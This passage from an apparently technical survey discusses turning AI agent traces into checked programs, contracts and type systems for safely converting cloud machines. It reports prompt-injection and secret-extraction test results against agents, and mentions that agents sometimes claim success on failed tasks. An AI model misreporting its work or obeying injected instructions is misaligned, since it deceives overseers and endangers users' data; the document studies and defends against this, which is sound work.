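Li's PreAct relies on running a program rather than on tracing where its values came from. It is for agents that operate ordinary software through the screen. After one successful run, a language model turns the trace into a state machine. Each state has a predicate, which is a condition the screen must meet, and each transition performs an action such as a tap. When the same kind of task comes up again, PreAct checks the predicate before every action. If all the checks pass, it carries out the steps without calling a model. If one fails, the agent takes over from the current screen.

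The published program for adding a phone contact has seven states and takes the first name, last name and number as parameters. Its predicates are fairly weak. After typing the first name, PreAct only checks that the last-name field is present, and the final state doesn't require the new contact to appear anywhere. A program like this can run to the end without saving a contact, and Li observed this with a program for the same task.

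PreAct therefore tests a new program before storing it. It resets the environment, runs the program from the beginning, and uses the benchmark's scoring code to check whether the task is done. The run must both finish without errors and pass the scoring check, because a passing score alone could come from a result left over from an earlier step.

To measure the value of this test, Li had agents attempt the same tasks twice, first with no stored programs and then with the programs from the first round. The table gives the average change in the number of tasks solved.

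| Benchmark | Tasks | Change with the test | Change without the test | Benefit of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15 | +1.2 | −1.4 | 2.6 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 6 | +0.2 | −2.4 | 2.6 |
| WebArena (websites) | 12 | −4.0 | −5.75 | 1.75 |

Without the test, stored programs made the agents perform worse on all three benchmarks. Even with the test, the agent did worse in the second round on WebArena than in the first, because the test rejected about 83% of the programs and the agent had nothing to run in their place. When Li let the agent solve those tasks from scratch, the loss shrank to 1.0 task. Muscle-Mem, which replays recorded actions without such checks and also calls the agent when a replay fails, had a similar loss of 0.75 tasks.

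The benchmarks are small, but testing before storage helped on all three. There is less evidence that the predicates help. On AndroidWorld, removing them reduced the number of tasks completed by an average of 0.67 over three matched trials, which could easily be chance. Li suggests that unexpected screens were rare in these short tasks, so the predicates had little to catch.

Successful replays on WebArena ran 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent. Testing and storing a program added 162% to the time of the original run on AndroidWorld and 217% on OSWorld, so the time saved depends on how often the task recurs. The programs didn't transfer well to new tasks. On 30 unfamiliar OSWorld tasks, agents with a store of programs succeeded 55.6% of the time, compared with about 67% in a single trial without the store.

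Two features of PreAct need care in the cloud. Its test repeats every action, which Li warns would duplicate a payment or an email. Using a test account avoids this problem if the operator creates a fresh machine for each trial. The handover to the agent is harder to accept because it would let an agent improvise on production infrastructure again.

Other systems also separate writing a program from accepting it. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) looks for shared patterns in successful traces, writes each one as Python code, and keeps only code that works on tasks set aside for testing. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes Zep Agent Skills, which records an agent's claim of success separately from any outside confirmation, because agents sometimes report success on tasks they failed. Using only successful traces, as SKILL-DISCO does, would be a mistake for the twelve machines, because two of the three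 runs failed and one of those contains the only evidence about the quota.

### Evidence from robots

*PyRUA-Dex* (Ruan, Lv and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the whole sequence, from exploration to a fixed program. In it, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra learned tasks for two-handed robots in simulation. Eight agents explored each task in parallel, and another agent combined their successful attempts into one Python program. A further agent improved the program using many different arrangements of the objects. The final program runs without a language model.

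On a benchmark of 26 tasks, the fixed programs succeeded in 61.5% of trials under the most varied conditions. An agent that used the same model to choose its actions during each trial succeeded in 25.6% with the same limit on steps. The agent's result comes from only 78 trials, but the gap is large. The agent matched the fixed programs only with ten times as many steps, using an average of 33.7 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per trial.

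Exploration alone produced programs that succeeded in 44.6% of trials on average, and the later improvement raised this to 60.6%. Ruan and colleagues explain that a program that has worked once may still be unreliable, because five stages that each succeed 80% of the time succeed together only 33% of the time. A single stage usually caused each failure they analysed. They could look for such weaknesses by running a program on up to 1,500 simulated arrangements, which would be slow and expensive with real cloud resources. Learning a task took a median of 427 million tokens for exploration and 214 million for improvement, so the method makes sense only for tasks that recur often.

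Failures can also be harder to undo on infrastructure than in the robot tasks. The simulator let agents return to an earlier state and try again, whereas a deleted production machine may be permanently lost. The robot results support moving the model's work to a test environment, but a 61.5% success rate would be unacceptable for the twelve machines.

### A program for the twelve machines

Under TraceCompiler's rules, the three invented traces would not justify a program, since only one ends with a completed conversion. A careful operator would repeat the successful run on several more machines. The traces are still enough to show how the extraction works. The table shows where each argument came from in the calls that changed something during the second run.

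| Call | Argument | Origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| `save_image` | `test-2` | User input | The request names this machine |
| `save_image` | `specialized` | Constant | Runs 2 and 3 both used it successfully; `generalized` failed in run 1 |
| `delete_machine` | `test-2` | User input | The request names this machine |
| `create_spot_machine` | `image-2` | Copied result | `save_image` returned it |
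| `assign_address` | `spot-2` | Copied result | `create_spot_machine` returned it |
| `assign_address` | `addr-2` | Copied result | The first `read_machine` returned it |

Creating the spot machine clearly depends on saving the image. The value `image-2` appears in the result of `save_image`, but not in the request or any other earlier result. The same is true of `image-3` in the third run. The program should therefore store the result of `save_image` in a variable and pass it to `create_spot_machine`.

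The address shows why the compiler has to search all earlier calls. The `read_machine` call just before `assign_address` returned the wrong address, `addr-9`. The right one came from the first call in the run.

But this method misses the most important rule about order, that a workflow must save a machine's image before deleting the machine. `delete_machine` uses nothing that `save_image` returns, and both calls take the machine's name from the request, so a workflow ordered only by the flow of values could delete the machine first. It could also run all twelve conversions at once, because they pass no values to one another. A contract can state that `save_image` needs an existing machine and that `delete_machine` removes it.

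The method also discards a useful call. In the third run, the agent read the spot quota, saw that it was full and carried on anyway. No later call used the quota numbers, so a compiler that removes unused lookups would remove this one, even though the program should check the quota before deleting anything.

The draft below keeps the recorded order and converts one machine at a time as a precaution, although the values passed between steps don't require either choice. It has no quota check because the one refusal observed has not yet been turned into a general rule.

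```
inputs: machines, keep_address
on any error or failed check: stop and alert an engineer

for each machine in machines:
    old = read_machine(machine)
    if old has a data disk:
        report "unsupported: data disk"
        continue with the next machine

    image = save_image(machine, kind=specialized)
    delete_machine(machine)
    new = create_spot_machine(image)

    if keep_address and old has a fixed address:
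        assign_address(new, old.fixed_address)

    result = read_machine(new)
    check that result is spot and running
    if keep_address and old has a fixed address:
        check that result has old.fixed_address
```

Even if none of the twelve machines has a data disk, the draft deletes the eleventh and then runs out of quota. It stops there, which takes one production machine out of service but leaves the twelfth running as a standard machine. Running all twelve conversions at once would be worse, because it could delete every machine and leave two of them only as images.

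The data-disk branch reports the machine as unsupported and leaves it unchanged, because the traces contain no evidence about data disks. Without this guard, the program would convert the machine like any other, and nobody would know until afterwards what had happened to its data.

*Trace2ST* (2026) gives a measured example of this kind of gap. It uses a language model to reconstruct the programs of industrial controllers from recordings of their inputs and outputs. Of 47 programs, 43 reproduced their recording exactly, and average agreement on new recordings was 94%. In an earlier trial on three artificial systems, one program matched its recording exactly but agreed with new recordings only 70% of the time. The original recording showed only the minimum length of a delay. The model set the delay to one second, but the correct value was 1.5 seconds.

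A compiler could detect that the data-disk field had the same value in every trace, but that alone wouldn't justify a guard. The test machines may also have shared a region, a size and an operating system, and guards on all of these would needlessly exclude many production machines. The data disk needs a guard because deleting the machine might destroy what is on it, and that judgement has to come from an engineer or from documentation. To support machines with data disks, the operator needs to run the missing experiment on a test machine that has one, using a marker file to check that the data survives.

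## Turning observations into rules about the infrastructure

To check the draft program, a verifier needs, besides its text, information about what each operation requires and what it changes. The text shows that `save_image` comes before `delete_machine`, but not that a deleted machine is gone, or that Azure can't take an image of a machine that no longer exists. Without these facts, the verifier has no grounds for rejecting a version with the two calls swapped. Yang and colleagues want the agent to state this information as symbolic rules.

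### Preconditions and effects

An action model is the set of preconditions and effects of every operation a program can call, or in other words one contract per operation. Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, use the standard formal version. A state `s` is the set of facts that are currently true. Each action `a` has a set of facts that must already be true, `pre(a)`, a set that it makes true, `add(a)`, and a set that it makes false, `del(a)`. The action can run only if `s` contains all of `pre(a)`, and it then produces a new state:

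```
new state = (s without del(a)) plus add(a)
```

A plan is valid if every action can run in the state left by the one before it and the last state contains the goal.

For a single conversion, the starting state is "the machine exists". Saving an image requires that fact and adds "an image exists". Deleting the machine requires the same fact and removes it. Creating the spot machine requires an image, so saving, deleting and creating in that order is valid. If the deletion comes first, the state is empty and `save_image` can't run, a rule about order that TraceCompiler's method missed. A checker can detect this error by comparing sets, without contacting Azure.

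### What the three runs reveal

Successful calls narrow down the preconditions, because a fact that was false when a call succeeded can't be one of them. In the invented traces, `save_image` succeeded on `test-2`, which had a fixed address, and on `test-3`, which had none, so Azure requires neither a fixed address nor the lack of one. Both machines were running and had no data disk, so either of those facts could still be a precondition.

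When a call fails, some precondition was probably false, but the failure alone doesn't show which one. `save_image` failed on `test-1`, which the trace describes in the same terms as `test-3`. The only recorded difference between the two calls is the kind of image the agent requested, so that is the most likely cause, unless the machines differed in some way that nobody recorded. The error message also supports this. Other failures are unrelated to the state of the resource. If Azure throttled a request and the agent treated this as a false precondition, it would learn a false rule.

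Comparing the state before and after a call shows the call's effects. The agent read `test-3` before deleting it and got "not found" afterwards, so deletion removes the machine. But the comparison covers only what the agent read. In the second run, the agent assigned the old machine's address to the new one. It didn't read the address between the deletion and the assignment, so the trace doesn't show whether the deletion or `assign_address` released it.

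### Requiring everything that has always been true

After three runs, many facts could still be preconditions. A cautious learner can treat them all as preconditions, permitting an action only when every fact that was true in all its past successes is true again. Stern and Juba (2017) analysed this approach, now called safe action-model learning, in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*.

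The real preconditions must have been true every time the action succeeded, so the facts that the learner requires include all of them. If all the required facts hold, the real preconditions hold too, and the action is guaranteed to run.

The drawback is that the learner refuses actions that would have worked. `delete_machine` succeeded twice in the traces, each time on a running standard machine with no data disk and a saved image. The learner would therefore refuse to delete a machine with a data disk, which is reasonable because no trace shows that this works. It would also refuse to delete a stopped machine, although Azure would almost certainly allow it. One successful deletion of a stopped machine would remove that requirement, and further successes can only make the rule less strict. Stern and Juba show that the number of recorded runs needed to make unnecessary refusals rare grows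 only moderately with the number of actions and facts, provided that new tasks resemble the recorded ones.

The learned rule also requires an image before a deletion. The company wants this requirement, but the learner inferred it only because an image happened to exist before every deletion in the runs. Azure will delete a machine that has no image, and the learner would drop the requirement as soon as the agent tried this in the test account. The contract should describe what Azure accepts, so the company's requirement belongs in the specification.

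The guarantee depends on three strong assumptions: an action always has the same result in the same state, its preconditions are a simple list of facts that must all hold, and the log records every relevant fact correctly. Clouds often violate the first assumption, for example when a region runs out of spare capacity. The second run violates the third, because the agent never read the spot quota before creating its machine. "Safe" here means only that the provider will accept the call, and Azure would accept a call to delete the wrong machine.

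### Rules mined from other people's files

An agent's own runs cover few situations, but public repositories contain thousands of infrastructure-as-code projects. *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) describes Zodiac, which finds candidate rules in Terraform files for Azure and tests them by deploying real resources. The rules catch mistakes that Terraform doesn't catch before deployment, such as putting a virtual machine and its network card in different regions, which Azure rejects.

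Zodiac searched about 6,000 projects, covering 52 types of resource. Its 84 templates define the forms a rule can take, such as "if a resource of type A connects to one of type B, a certain attribute must be equal in both". Filling in the templates produced about 9,800 candidate rules, of which Zodiac discarded about 5,600 based on their confidence and lift. For a rule "if X, then Y", confidence is the share of cases with X that also have Y. Lift is that share divided by how common Y is overall, so a lift of 1 means that X makes no difference to how often Y occurs. Numerical limits, such as how many network cards a certain size of machine can have, often appear too rarely in public files, so Zodiac queried GPT-4 for them, using a prompt that instructed it to consult reliable sources such as the provider's documentation.

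Statistics can only show what customers usually do, so Zodiac tests what Azure requires by deploying two very similar configurations, one that obeys the candidate rule and one that breaks it. The rule passes if the first deployment succeeds and the second fails.

This works only if the second configuration breaks no other rule. Suppose the candidate rule is that a network can have only one gateway. Adding a second gateway to the same subnet (a section of the network) would also break a rule that allows only one gateway per subnet, so either rule could explain the failure. Zodiac puts the new gateway in a new subnet whose addresses don't overlap with the old one's. It finds such changes with a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions. When Qiu and colleagues ignored the other rules, each failing configuration broke an average of 4.8 genuine rules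 and 11.8 false candidates.

The tests finished within three days and typically cost less than a dollar each. Of the candidates, 539 passed, but further tests and a manual review showed that 29 of these were false. Qiu and colleagues used the remaining 510 to find mistakes in 85 projects, 2.0% of those they checked. A GitHub search for violations of just three rules found more than 200 other faulty repositories.

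The rules also exposed four broken examples in the documentation for Terraform's Azure plug-in, which its developers then fixed. One example gave an application gateway a "Basic" public address where Azure requires a "Standard" one. Changing only that word would have caused another error, because the address was also set to be assigned dynamically, which Azure allows only for Basic addresses.

One of Zodiac's false rules, that a machine connected to a network must name a source image, matters for the twelve machines. A customer can attach an existing disk instead, but so few projects did this that Zodiac missed the option. Its test without an image failed because the file still specified that Azure should build the machine from one. The forum users who answered sgrIRL had rebuilt their machines from existing disks, so an agent that followed this rule would have rejected a workable alternative.

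Zodiac doesn't cover rules that depend on the region or the subscription, including quotas, so none of its 510 rules would detect a program that exceeds the company's limit of 40 virtual CPUs.

A rule about Terraform files may not apply to a program that calls Azure directly. In Zodiac's tests, 9% of the failures came from Terraform's plug-in before it had sent any request to Azure. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a rule that a spot machine must declare an eviction policy, even though Azure has a default. An agent that borrows such rules should test them again through the interface its program will use.

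### Rules written as code

Counters and chains of events are awkward to describe as lists of facts. Two systems from 2026 instead have a language model write the rules of an unfamiliar environment as a program that predicts the result of each action. Both have been tested only on games, where a wrong guess wastes a few moves or forces a restart. Their main benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small visual games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

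In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a program that takes the current situation and an action and predicts what the agent will see next. The software around the agent, also called Schema, runs every recorded action through this program and lists the wrong predictions, which the agent uses to revise the program. Replaying the whole history matters because a correction for one case can break others. In one game without this check, a revision reduced the program's accuracy from 42 of 43 recorded steps to 30 of 46.

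The agent can then use the program as a simulator to search for a plan. While the plan runs, Schema compares each result with the prediction and cancels the remaining actions at the first difference.

A rule can fit all the past data and still be wrong. In a text game, an agent had to work out which strings of letters a hidden rule accepted. It learned that `a` was accepted and guessed that accepted strings end in "a", which fitted everything it had seen. When the game rejected `ba`, the agent guessed that accepted strings start and end in "a", but the game then accepted `ac`. Its third guess, that they contain more a's than b's, agreed with three further queries and gave the right answer for all eight strings in the final quiz. The agent corrected itself because it kept trying new strings that could prove it wrong, and replaying old observations would not have been enough to do this.

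A wrong rule can do more damage when a long plan depends on it. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the player has limited energy and can refuel at stations that work only once. An agent assumed that the stations were reusable and committed to a 43-action plan that returned to a used one. The first action contradicted this assumption, because the station disappeared although the program had predicted it would stay. But Zeng and colleagues had switched off the step-by-step comparison of predictions with observations for this experiment, so the agent carried out the other 42 actions and ran out of energy. With the comparison on, it would have stopped after the first action. Checks during execution can protect infrastructure in the same way, but only if the first wrong prediction comes before an irreversible step such as a deletion.

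The other system, described by Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, also replays past observations and revises its program when a prediction fails. In addition, it keeps notes in English for ideas that are still too vague to program, and it counts how often each action has had each effect on each type of object. The games are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. If the counts show two different results for what looks like one situation, the program must be overlooking something. OPINE-World looks for a property that separates the two results and divides the observations accordingly. It then gives each group a score that tells the agent where to explore:

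```
priority = 1 - (count of the most common result) / (1 + number of observations)
```

This method suits the quota problem. Across the three runs, `create_spot_machine` succeeded once and failed once. If we divide the calls by whether any quota was free, each group has one observation and a priority of 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. After ten identical results, a group's priority would be 1 − 10/11, or about 0.09. The split suggests that quota is the missing condition, but the 0.5 scores reflect how little evidence there is. In a real cloud, results can also differ because of spare capacity that customers can't observe, and no split of the records would explain those differences.

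The table shows results on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The score combines levels completed with actions used, and 100% corresponds to first-time human players.

| System | Model | Score | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 14 |
| Schema | Claude Fable 5 | 99.2% | 25 |
| Ordinary coding agent | Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | not given here |
| Schema | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.1% | 22 |
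| OPINE-World | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 20 |

Zeng and colleagues tested which parts of Schema mattered by removing them one at a time, using Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took humans the most actions. The full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 62.3% without the replay of past observations, and to 58.8% when notes in prose replaced the program of rules. It fell furthest, to 52.4%, without the step-by-step comparison, which lets the system abandon a plan based on those rules.

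Courtis and colleagues report that OPINE-World's score fell by 20.24 points without its counts of effects. They also compare its full score with a lower score of 1.5% for Opus 4.8 alone. However, Zeng and colleagues list 1.5% as Opus 4.8's score on a separate, private set of games, so the two scores may not come from the same games.

### What a planner gains from a model

Once an action model exists, software can use it to put calls in order. Shrestha and colleagues measure how much this helps using CGAP, a system that reads the descriptions of the available tools and turns each tool's required inputs into preconditions and its outputs into effects. A language model translates the user's request into goals, and a classical planner, a search program with no language model in it, finds a valid sequence of calls. During execution, a language model chooses where each argument comes from, and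 software checks every call against the action model before it runs.

Shrestha and colleagues compared CGAP with an ordinary tool-calling agent, using three language models on four benchmarks. CGAP scored higher in all 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on ToolSandbox, where some tools work only under certain conditions. For example, the agent can't send a message unless cellular service is on. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, the score rose from 52.3% to 81.2%.

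A language model then wrote the plans in place of the planner, with the rest of CGAP unchanged. With the two open models, scores fell by 4.4 to 16.8 points. With GPT-5 mini, the strongest of the three, the planner's advantage ranged from −0.1 to 4.8 points and was clear only on ToolSandbox. Today's best models are much stronger than GPT-5 mini, so the planner might help them even less. A valid plan is still worth having for a job that deletes machines, because a language model that usually gets the order of steps right can occasionally get it wrong.

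Tracking the facts that an action makes false improved results on some tasks. A simpler planner that ignored these facts did about as well as the full planner on three benchmarks, but on the ToolSandbox tasks that depend on device settings, it scored 8.9 points below the full planner's 98.4%. The ordinary agent scored 62.8% on these tasks, or 79.6% when given the same rules as written notes. Shrestha and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, so the experiment shows that having them helps but not how to learn them.

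CGAP's planner would need more detail for the twelve machines. It records whether a value is available, but not what the value belongs to. For a request about the weather in Paris and Nice, its plan contains only one city lookup, because the planner treats "coordinates" as available after the first. The language model has to add the lookup for Nice during execution. If the planner handled the twelve machines the same way, one saved image would satisfy the precondition for creating all twelve spot machines. The contracts therefore have to name the machine each image came from.

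### Contracts for the twelve machines

The contracts below cover the three main calls. They rely on every machine in the example having 4 virtual CPUs. `spot_used` is the number of virtual CPUs that count against the company's spot quota, and `spot_limit` is that quota.

```
save_image(m, kind=specialized) -> i
    before: m exists
    after:  i exists and is an image of m
            m still exists

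delete_machine(m)
    before: m exists and is a standard machine
    after:  m no longer exists
            images of m still exist
            spot_used has not changed

create_spot_machine(i) -> s
    before: i exists
            spot_used + 4 <= spot_limit
    after:  s exists, has spot priority and was built from i
            spot_used has risen by 4
```

The evidence for these lines varies:

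| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Saving an image requires an existing machine | Common sense; no run tried it on a missing machine |
| An image survives the deletion of its machine | In run 2, the agent built `spot-2` from `image-2` after deleting `test-2` |
| Deleting a standard machine frees no spot quota | In run 3, usage was 4 before the deletion and 4 in the error message after it; Microsoft's rules agree |
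| Each creation uses 4 virtual CPUs of spot quota | Usage was 4 at the start of run 3, after run 2 had created one machine |
| A creation requires 4 free virtual CPUs | The refusal in run 3 and Microsoft's rules |

The agent found the last rule only because its test quota was so small. If the quota had been 100 and the agent had converted three machines, 100, 96 and 92 virtual CPUs would have been free before the three creations, and all three would have succeeded. These results would fit a rule that a creation needs 4 free virtual CPUs, but they would fit a requirement of 1 or 50, or no requirement at all, just as well. More conversions would not show which was right as long as plenty of quota remained. The agent could learn that usage rises by 4 by reading the quota before and after each creation, but it still would not have seen Azure refuse a creation.

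A program written in Schema's style could leave out the limit and still predict every step of these traces correctly. Safe action-model learning would avoid the error only if the log recorded the free quota. If the learner applied the same caution to the free quota, it would require at least 92 free virtual CPUs, because no creation in the log had succeeded with fewer. That rule would block the creation of even one spot machine under the production quota of 40.

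The small quota doesn't determine the exact requirement either. One creation succeeded with 4 virtual CPUs free and another failed with none, so the traces alone are consistent with any requirement from 1 to 4. A trial with 3 free would show whether all 4 are needed. Microsoft's documentation already gives the requirement, which is a good reason to combine documents with experiments.

With the contracts in place, the program needs the quota lookup that TraceCompiler would have discarded, because the lookup supplies the `spot_used` and `spot_limit` values needed to tell whether a creation can succeed. The contracts don't cover data disks, so the program still needs its guard.

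Even when every precondition holds, `create_spot_machine` can fail for lack of spare capacity. A colleague could also use up the quota between the lookup and the creation. The model therefore has to include a failed creation as a possible outcome and describe what it leaves behind. The third run shows this only in part, because the agent confirmed that `test-3` was gone but never checked that `image-3` was still there.

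## Type checking the program

Writing contracts for the twelve machines took evidence from runs and documents. A type checker can find many mistakes with much less information. A type is a kind of value, such as a number, a piece of text or an image of a machine. An engineer declares which types each operation accepts and returns, and the type checker then goes through the program's text. At the line `new = create_spot_machine(image)`, it checks that `image` has the type that `create_spot_machine` accepts, and records that `new` has the type the operation returns. If any call doesn't match, the checker rejects the whole program before any of it runs.

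The checker examines every branch, including those that no test run has reached. It can't determine which branch a run will take, so it also rejects some programs that would have worked. It catches more errors when the types distinguish values more finely.

The coarsest choice is to give everything the same type. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) describes a formal language for agents in which every model input and output is a string, meaning plain text. Liu used Coq, software that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a well-typed agent in this language either returns a value of its declared type or stops at an explicit check. But a machine's name, an image's name and an error message from Azure are all strings, so the type checker would accept any of them in place of another.

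### Checking fields and formats

A schema lists the fields that an operation expects and the format of each:

```
create_spot_machine
    image:   text, required
    region:  "westeurope" or "northeurope", required
    disk_gb: whole number, at least 30
```

The author writes one schema for each operation, and agent tools often come with one already. Software can use the schema to reject a call that leaves out the image or misspells the region.

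The system in *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (2025) applies such checks twice. When an engineer assembles a workflow, it confirms that every tool call supplies the required fields with the declared types. It checks inputs and outputs again during the run, because nobody knows beforehand what an outside service will return. It also converts some values automatically, for example from text to numbers, which saves programming work but can hide a mistake.

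Passing the machine name `test-2` as the image satisfies the schema, because both names are text in the same format.

### Separate types for machines and images

The remedy is to give each kind of identifier its own type:

```
type MachineId
type ImageId

save_image(m: MachineId) -> ImageId
delete_machine(m: MachineId) -> Done
create_spot_machine(i: ImageId) -> MachineId
```

Suppose the agent writes `create_spot_machine(machine)` in the draft program when it means `create_spot_machine(image)`. If both identifiers are plain text, the program saves an image, deletes the running machine and only then gets an error from Azure, which has no image with that name. With separate types, the checker finds a `MachineId` where it needs an `ImageId` and rejects the program before it contacts Azure. The author only has to declare one type for each kind of resource and use it consistently, so this is probably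 the useful check that takes the least work.

The author can also make `ImageId` opaque, so the program can't construct one from text. It can only get one from `save_image` or from another operation that the author provides. This prevents the mistake of treating `image-2` in a trace as a fixed name and building all twelve machines from it. The type checker would still accept a program that saves one image before the loop and uses it twelve times, since every type would match.

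In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested opaque types on an agent that writes bibliographies. The function that writes entries to the file accepts only entries of an opaque type, which the agent can get only by fetching them from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Across 100 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, none of the agent's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or DOI (a paper's permanent identifier). An ordinary agent with a web search tool got 19 of its 1,002 citations wrong.

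The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of types, because the ordinary agent composed its entries from search results and memory. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a single tool that fetches an entry and writes it to the file would also have prevented invented entries. Types give the agent more freedom than that tool would, letting it sort and filter the entries in code before writing them.

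### Types that limit what code may do

Types can also restrict a program's effects, its interactions with the outside world, such as reading a file or deleting a machine. In Haskell, a function's type includes its effects. Zhou and colleagues describe a public calculator for which an agent writes code to answer each question. The code must have the type `Int`, which means it produces a whole number and has no effects. If a user asks it to delete all files and then compute a factorial, the model may write code that does both, but that code has the type `IO Int`, so the checker rejects it.

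For the cloud, an author could define one effect type for reading and another for making changes:

```
report  : List MachineId -> ReadCloud Report
convert : MachineId -> ChangeCloud MachineId
```

The author must decide which operations belong to each type and must hide Haskell's general `IO` functions from the agent. A version of `report` that deletes a machine would then fail the type check.

A capability is a more specific permission, a value that code must hold to do something and that it can't forge. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, in which an agent writes Scala programs instead of calling tools directly. Capture checking, an experimental feature of the Scala compiler, works out which capabilities each function can use and records them in its type. A function of type `String ->{f} String` takes and returns text and may use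 the capability `f`, such as access to a file. A function of type `String -> String` is pure, which means it can't use any capabilities.

TACIT relies on this distinction to protect secrets. A secret file arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`, and code can process the contents only with a pure function, whose result stays in the wrapper. The agent can therefore have a trusted local model summarise a secret report and save the summary in a protected file, but it can't send the text over the network or print it where the agent's own model would see it. TACIT can also grant access to a directory for just one block of code, and the compiler rejects code that tries to keep that access for later.

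The same technique can confine deletion to one part of the conversion program:

```
read_machine(m: MachineId, r: Reader) -> MachineInfo
delete_machine(m: MachineId, d: Deleter) -> Done

check_result(m: MachineId, r: Reader) -> Bool
```

Suppose the agent writes a version of `check_result` that deletes any new machine that isn't running, so that the program can try again. This would also delete a machine that was only slow to start. But `check_result` receives a `Reader` and no `Deleter`, so its call to `delete_machine` doesn't compile. The main loop needs a `Deleter`, so the restriction gives no protection there.

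Odersky and colleagues wrote about 1,000 lines of reusable Scala, plus a few hundred lines of typed functions for each of two customer-service domains. They also had to forbid features that bypass the type system, such as looking up functions by name during execution. External commands are a loophole that matters a great deal for infrastructure, because the compiler can't check what they do. A program with permission to run `az`, Azure's command-line tool, could delete anything its credentials allow, so the program's author needs a typed function for each operation instead.

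To test whether TACIT protects secrets, Odersky and colleagues paired each of 12 user tasks with 10 prompt injections and added 11 requests that asked for secrets directly or under a false pretext. They ran these 131 trials on each model with and without the wrapper.

| Model | Trials without a leak, wrapper on | Wrapper off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 of 131 | 129 of 131 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 of 131 | 120 of 131 |

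Most of the difference comes from the 11 malicious requests, eight of which MiniMax M2.5 granted when the wrapper was off. Sonnet resisted all 120 injections without help from types, so those trials provide little evidence about the method. Odersky and colleagues then tested TACIT on AgentDojo, a standard set of injection attacks in four settings, where one attack in 1,898 trials succeeded.

### Code that has to fit a gap

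Several of the same researchers built LACUNA, which has a model write code for a gap in a program that is already running. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, call this a typed hole. A developer could write:

```
val convert: MachineId => SpotId =
    agent("convert a standard machine to spot")
```

The type on the first line requires a function that takes a machine's identifier and returns a spot machine's identifier. When execution reaches the gap, LACUNA sends the model the request, the required type, the surrounding code and a list of the functions and variables available there. The model returns Scala code, which LACUNA inserts into the gap and compiles with the ordinary Scala compiler. If the code compiles, it runs. Otherwise, LACUNA sends the compiler's error messages to the model and requests new code, up to a fixed number of attempts.

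If any line fails the check, none of the code runs. In one example, a model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. An unchecked script could change the balance before anyone noticed the error, but under LACUNA the balance stays at 100. Likewise, code that deletes a machine would never start if a later line contained a type error. This protection ends once the code passes the check. If Azure then rejects the third call, the effects of the first two remain.

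LACUNA calls the model during execution, so nobody can review the code beforehand. An operator could instead fill the gap in the test environment and keep the result. This would be a small change, because LACUNA compiles a function like `convert` once and can apply it many times without calling the model again.

Zhao and colleagues first ran about 400 test cases without a model, each pairing a program with code that should or should not fit it. All behaved as expected, which is evidence that the software works as designed. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote, and the model needed an average of 0.7 retries per question. The model answered 27.1% of the questions correctly, but they did not run an ordinary agent for comparison.

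LACUNA can also restrict capabilities as TACIT does. With these restrictions on, seven of 949 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of 949 against o4-mini. Zhao and colleagues explain that types can't stop an attacker who talks the model into misusing a permission the task requires.

### Extending a language's guarantees to an agent

A programming language's guarantees normally cover code written before the program starts. Zhou and colleagues prove that these guarantees can also cover code that an agent writes during execution. Their Haskell library, ELBA, provides a function `agent` that asks a model for a program of a given type, checks it and runs it. That program can call `agent` again, for example after reading some data.

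The theorem concerns any property that a type guarantees. Let `traces(e)` be the set of sequences of externally visible tool calls that a program `e` can produce, and let `P` be a statement about such sets, such as "no sequence contains a deletion". `P` is a property of the type `t` if every program of that type satisfies it:

```
if e has type t, then P(traces(e)) is true
```

According to the theorem, adding `agent` preserves every property of this kind that holds in the original language. The proof replaces each `agent` call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the answer, and returns either the result or "nothing". The answer may contain further `agent` calls, so the proof replaces those as well, working up from a nesting depth of zero, where the function always returns "nothing". The resulting program is in the original language and has the same type and traces, so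 the original guarantee applies to it.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The whole system is in the host language, including the code that calls the model and handles retries.
- The checker examines all agent-written code before it runs, and the code can't bypass the type system. Haskell has functions that do bypass it, so the agent has to use a restricted version of the language, Safe Haskell.
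- There is a limit on how deeply `agent` calls can be nested.
- The model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues argue that randomness makes no difference to the properties they study.

The theorem holds even if the model is incompetent or dishonest, but it guarantees nothing beyond what the types already did. If someone mistakenly gives `delete_machine` a read-only type, agent-written code can delete machines just as human-written code can. Zhou and colleagues give their proof on paper. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) covers rules about where information may flow, and the software Lean has checked its proofs, including those about the program that calls the model.

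If a program is complete before it runs and contains no `agent` calls, the language's ordinary guarantees already cover it. The theorem matters for workflows that leave a choice to a model, such as the one TraceCompiler produced for requesting money through Venmo.

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, combining 21 user tasks with five attacks each. All four models resisted every attack even without a security policy, so the researchers simulated a worse case. Whenever a model's input contained the attack's marker, they replaced the whole prompt with that input, leaving the model with only the attacker's instructions. Over seven repetitions, or 735 trials per model, 15% to 42% of the attacks succeeded without the policy and none succeeded with it.

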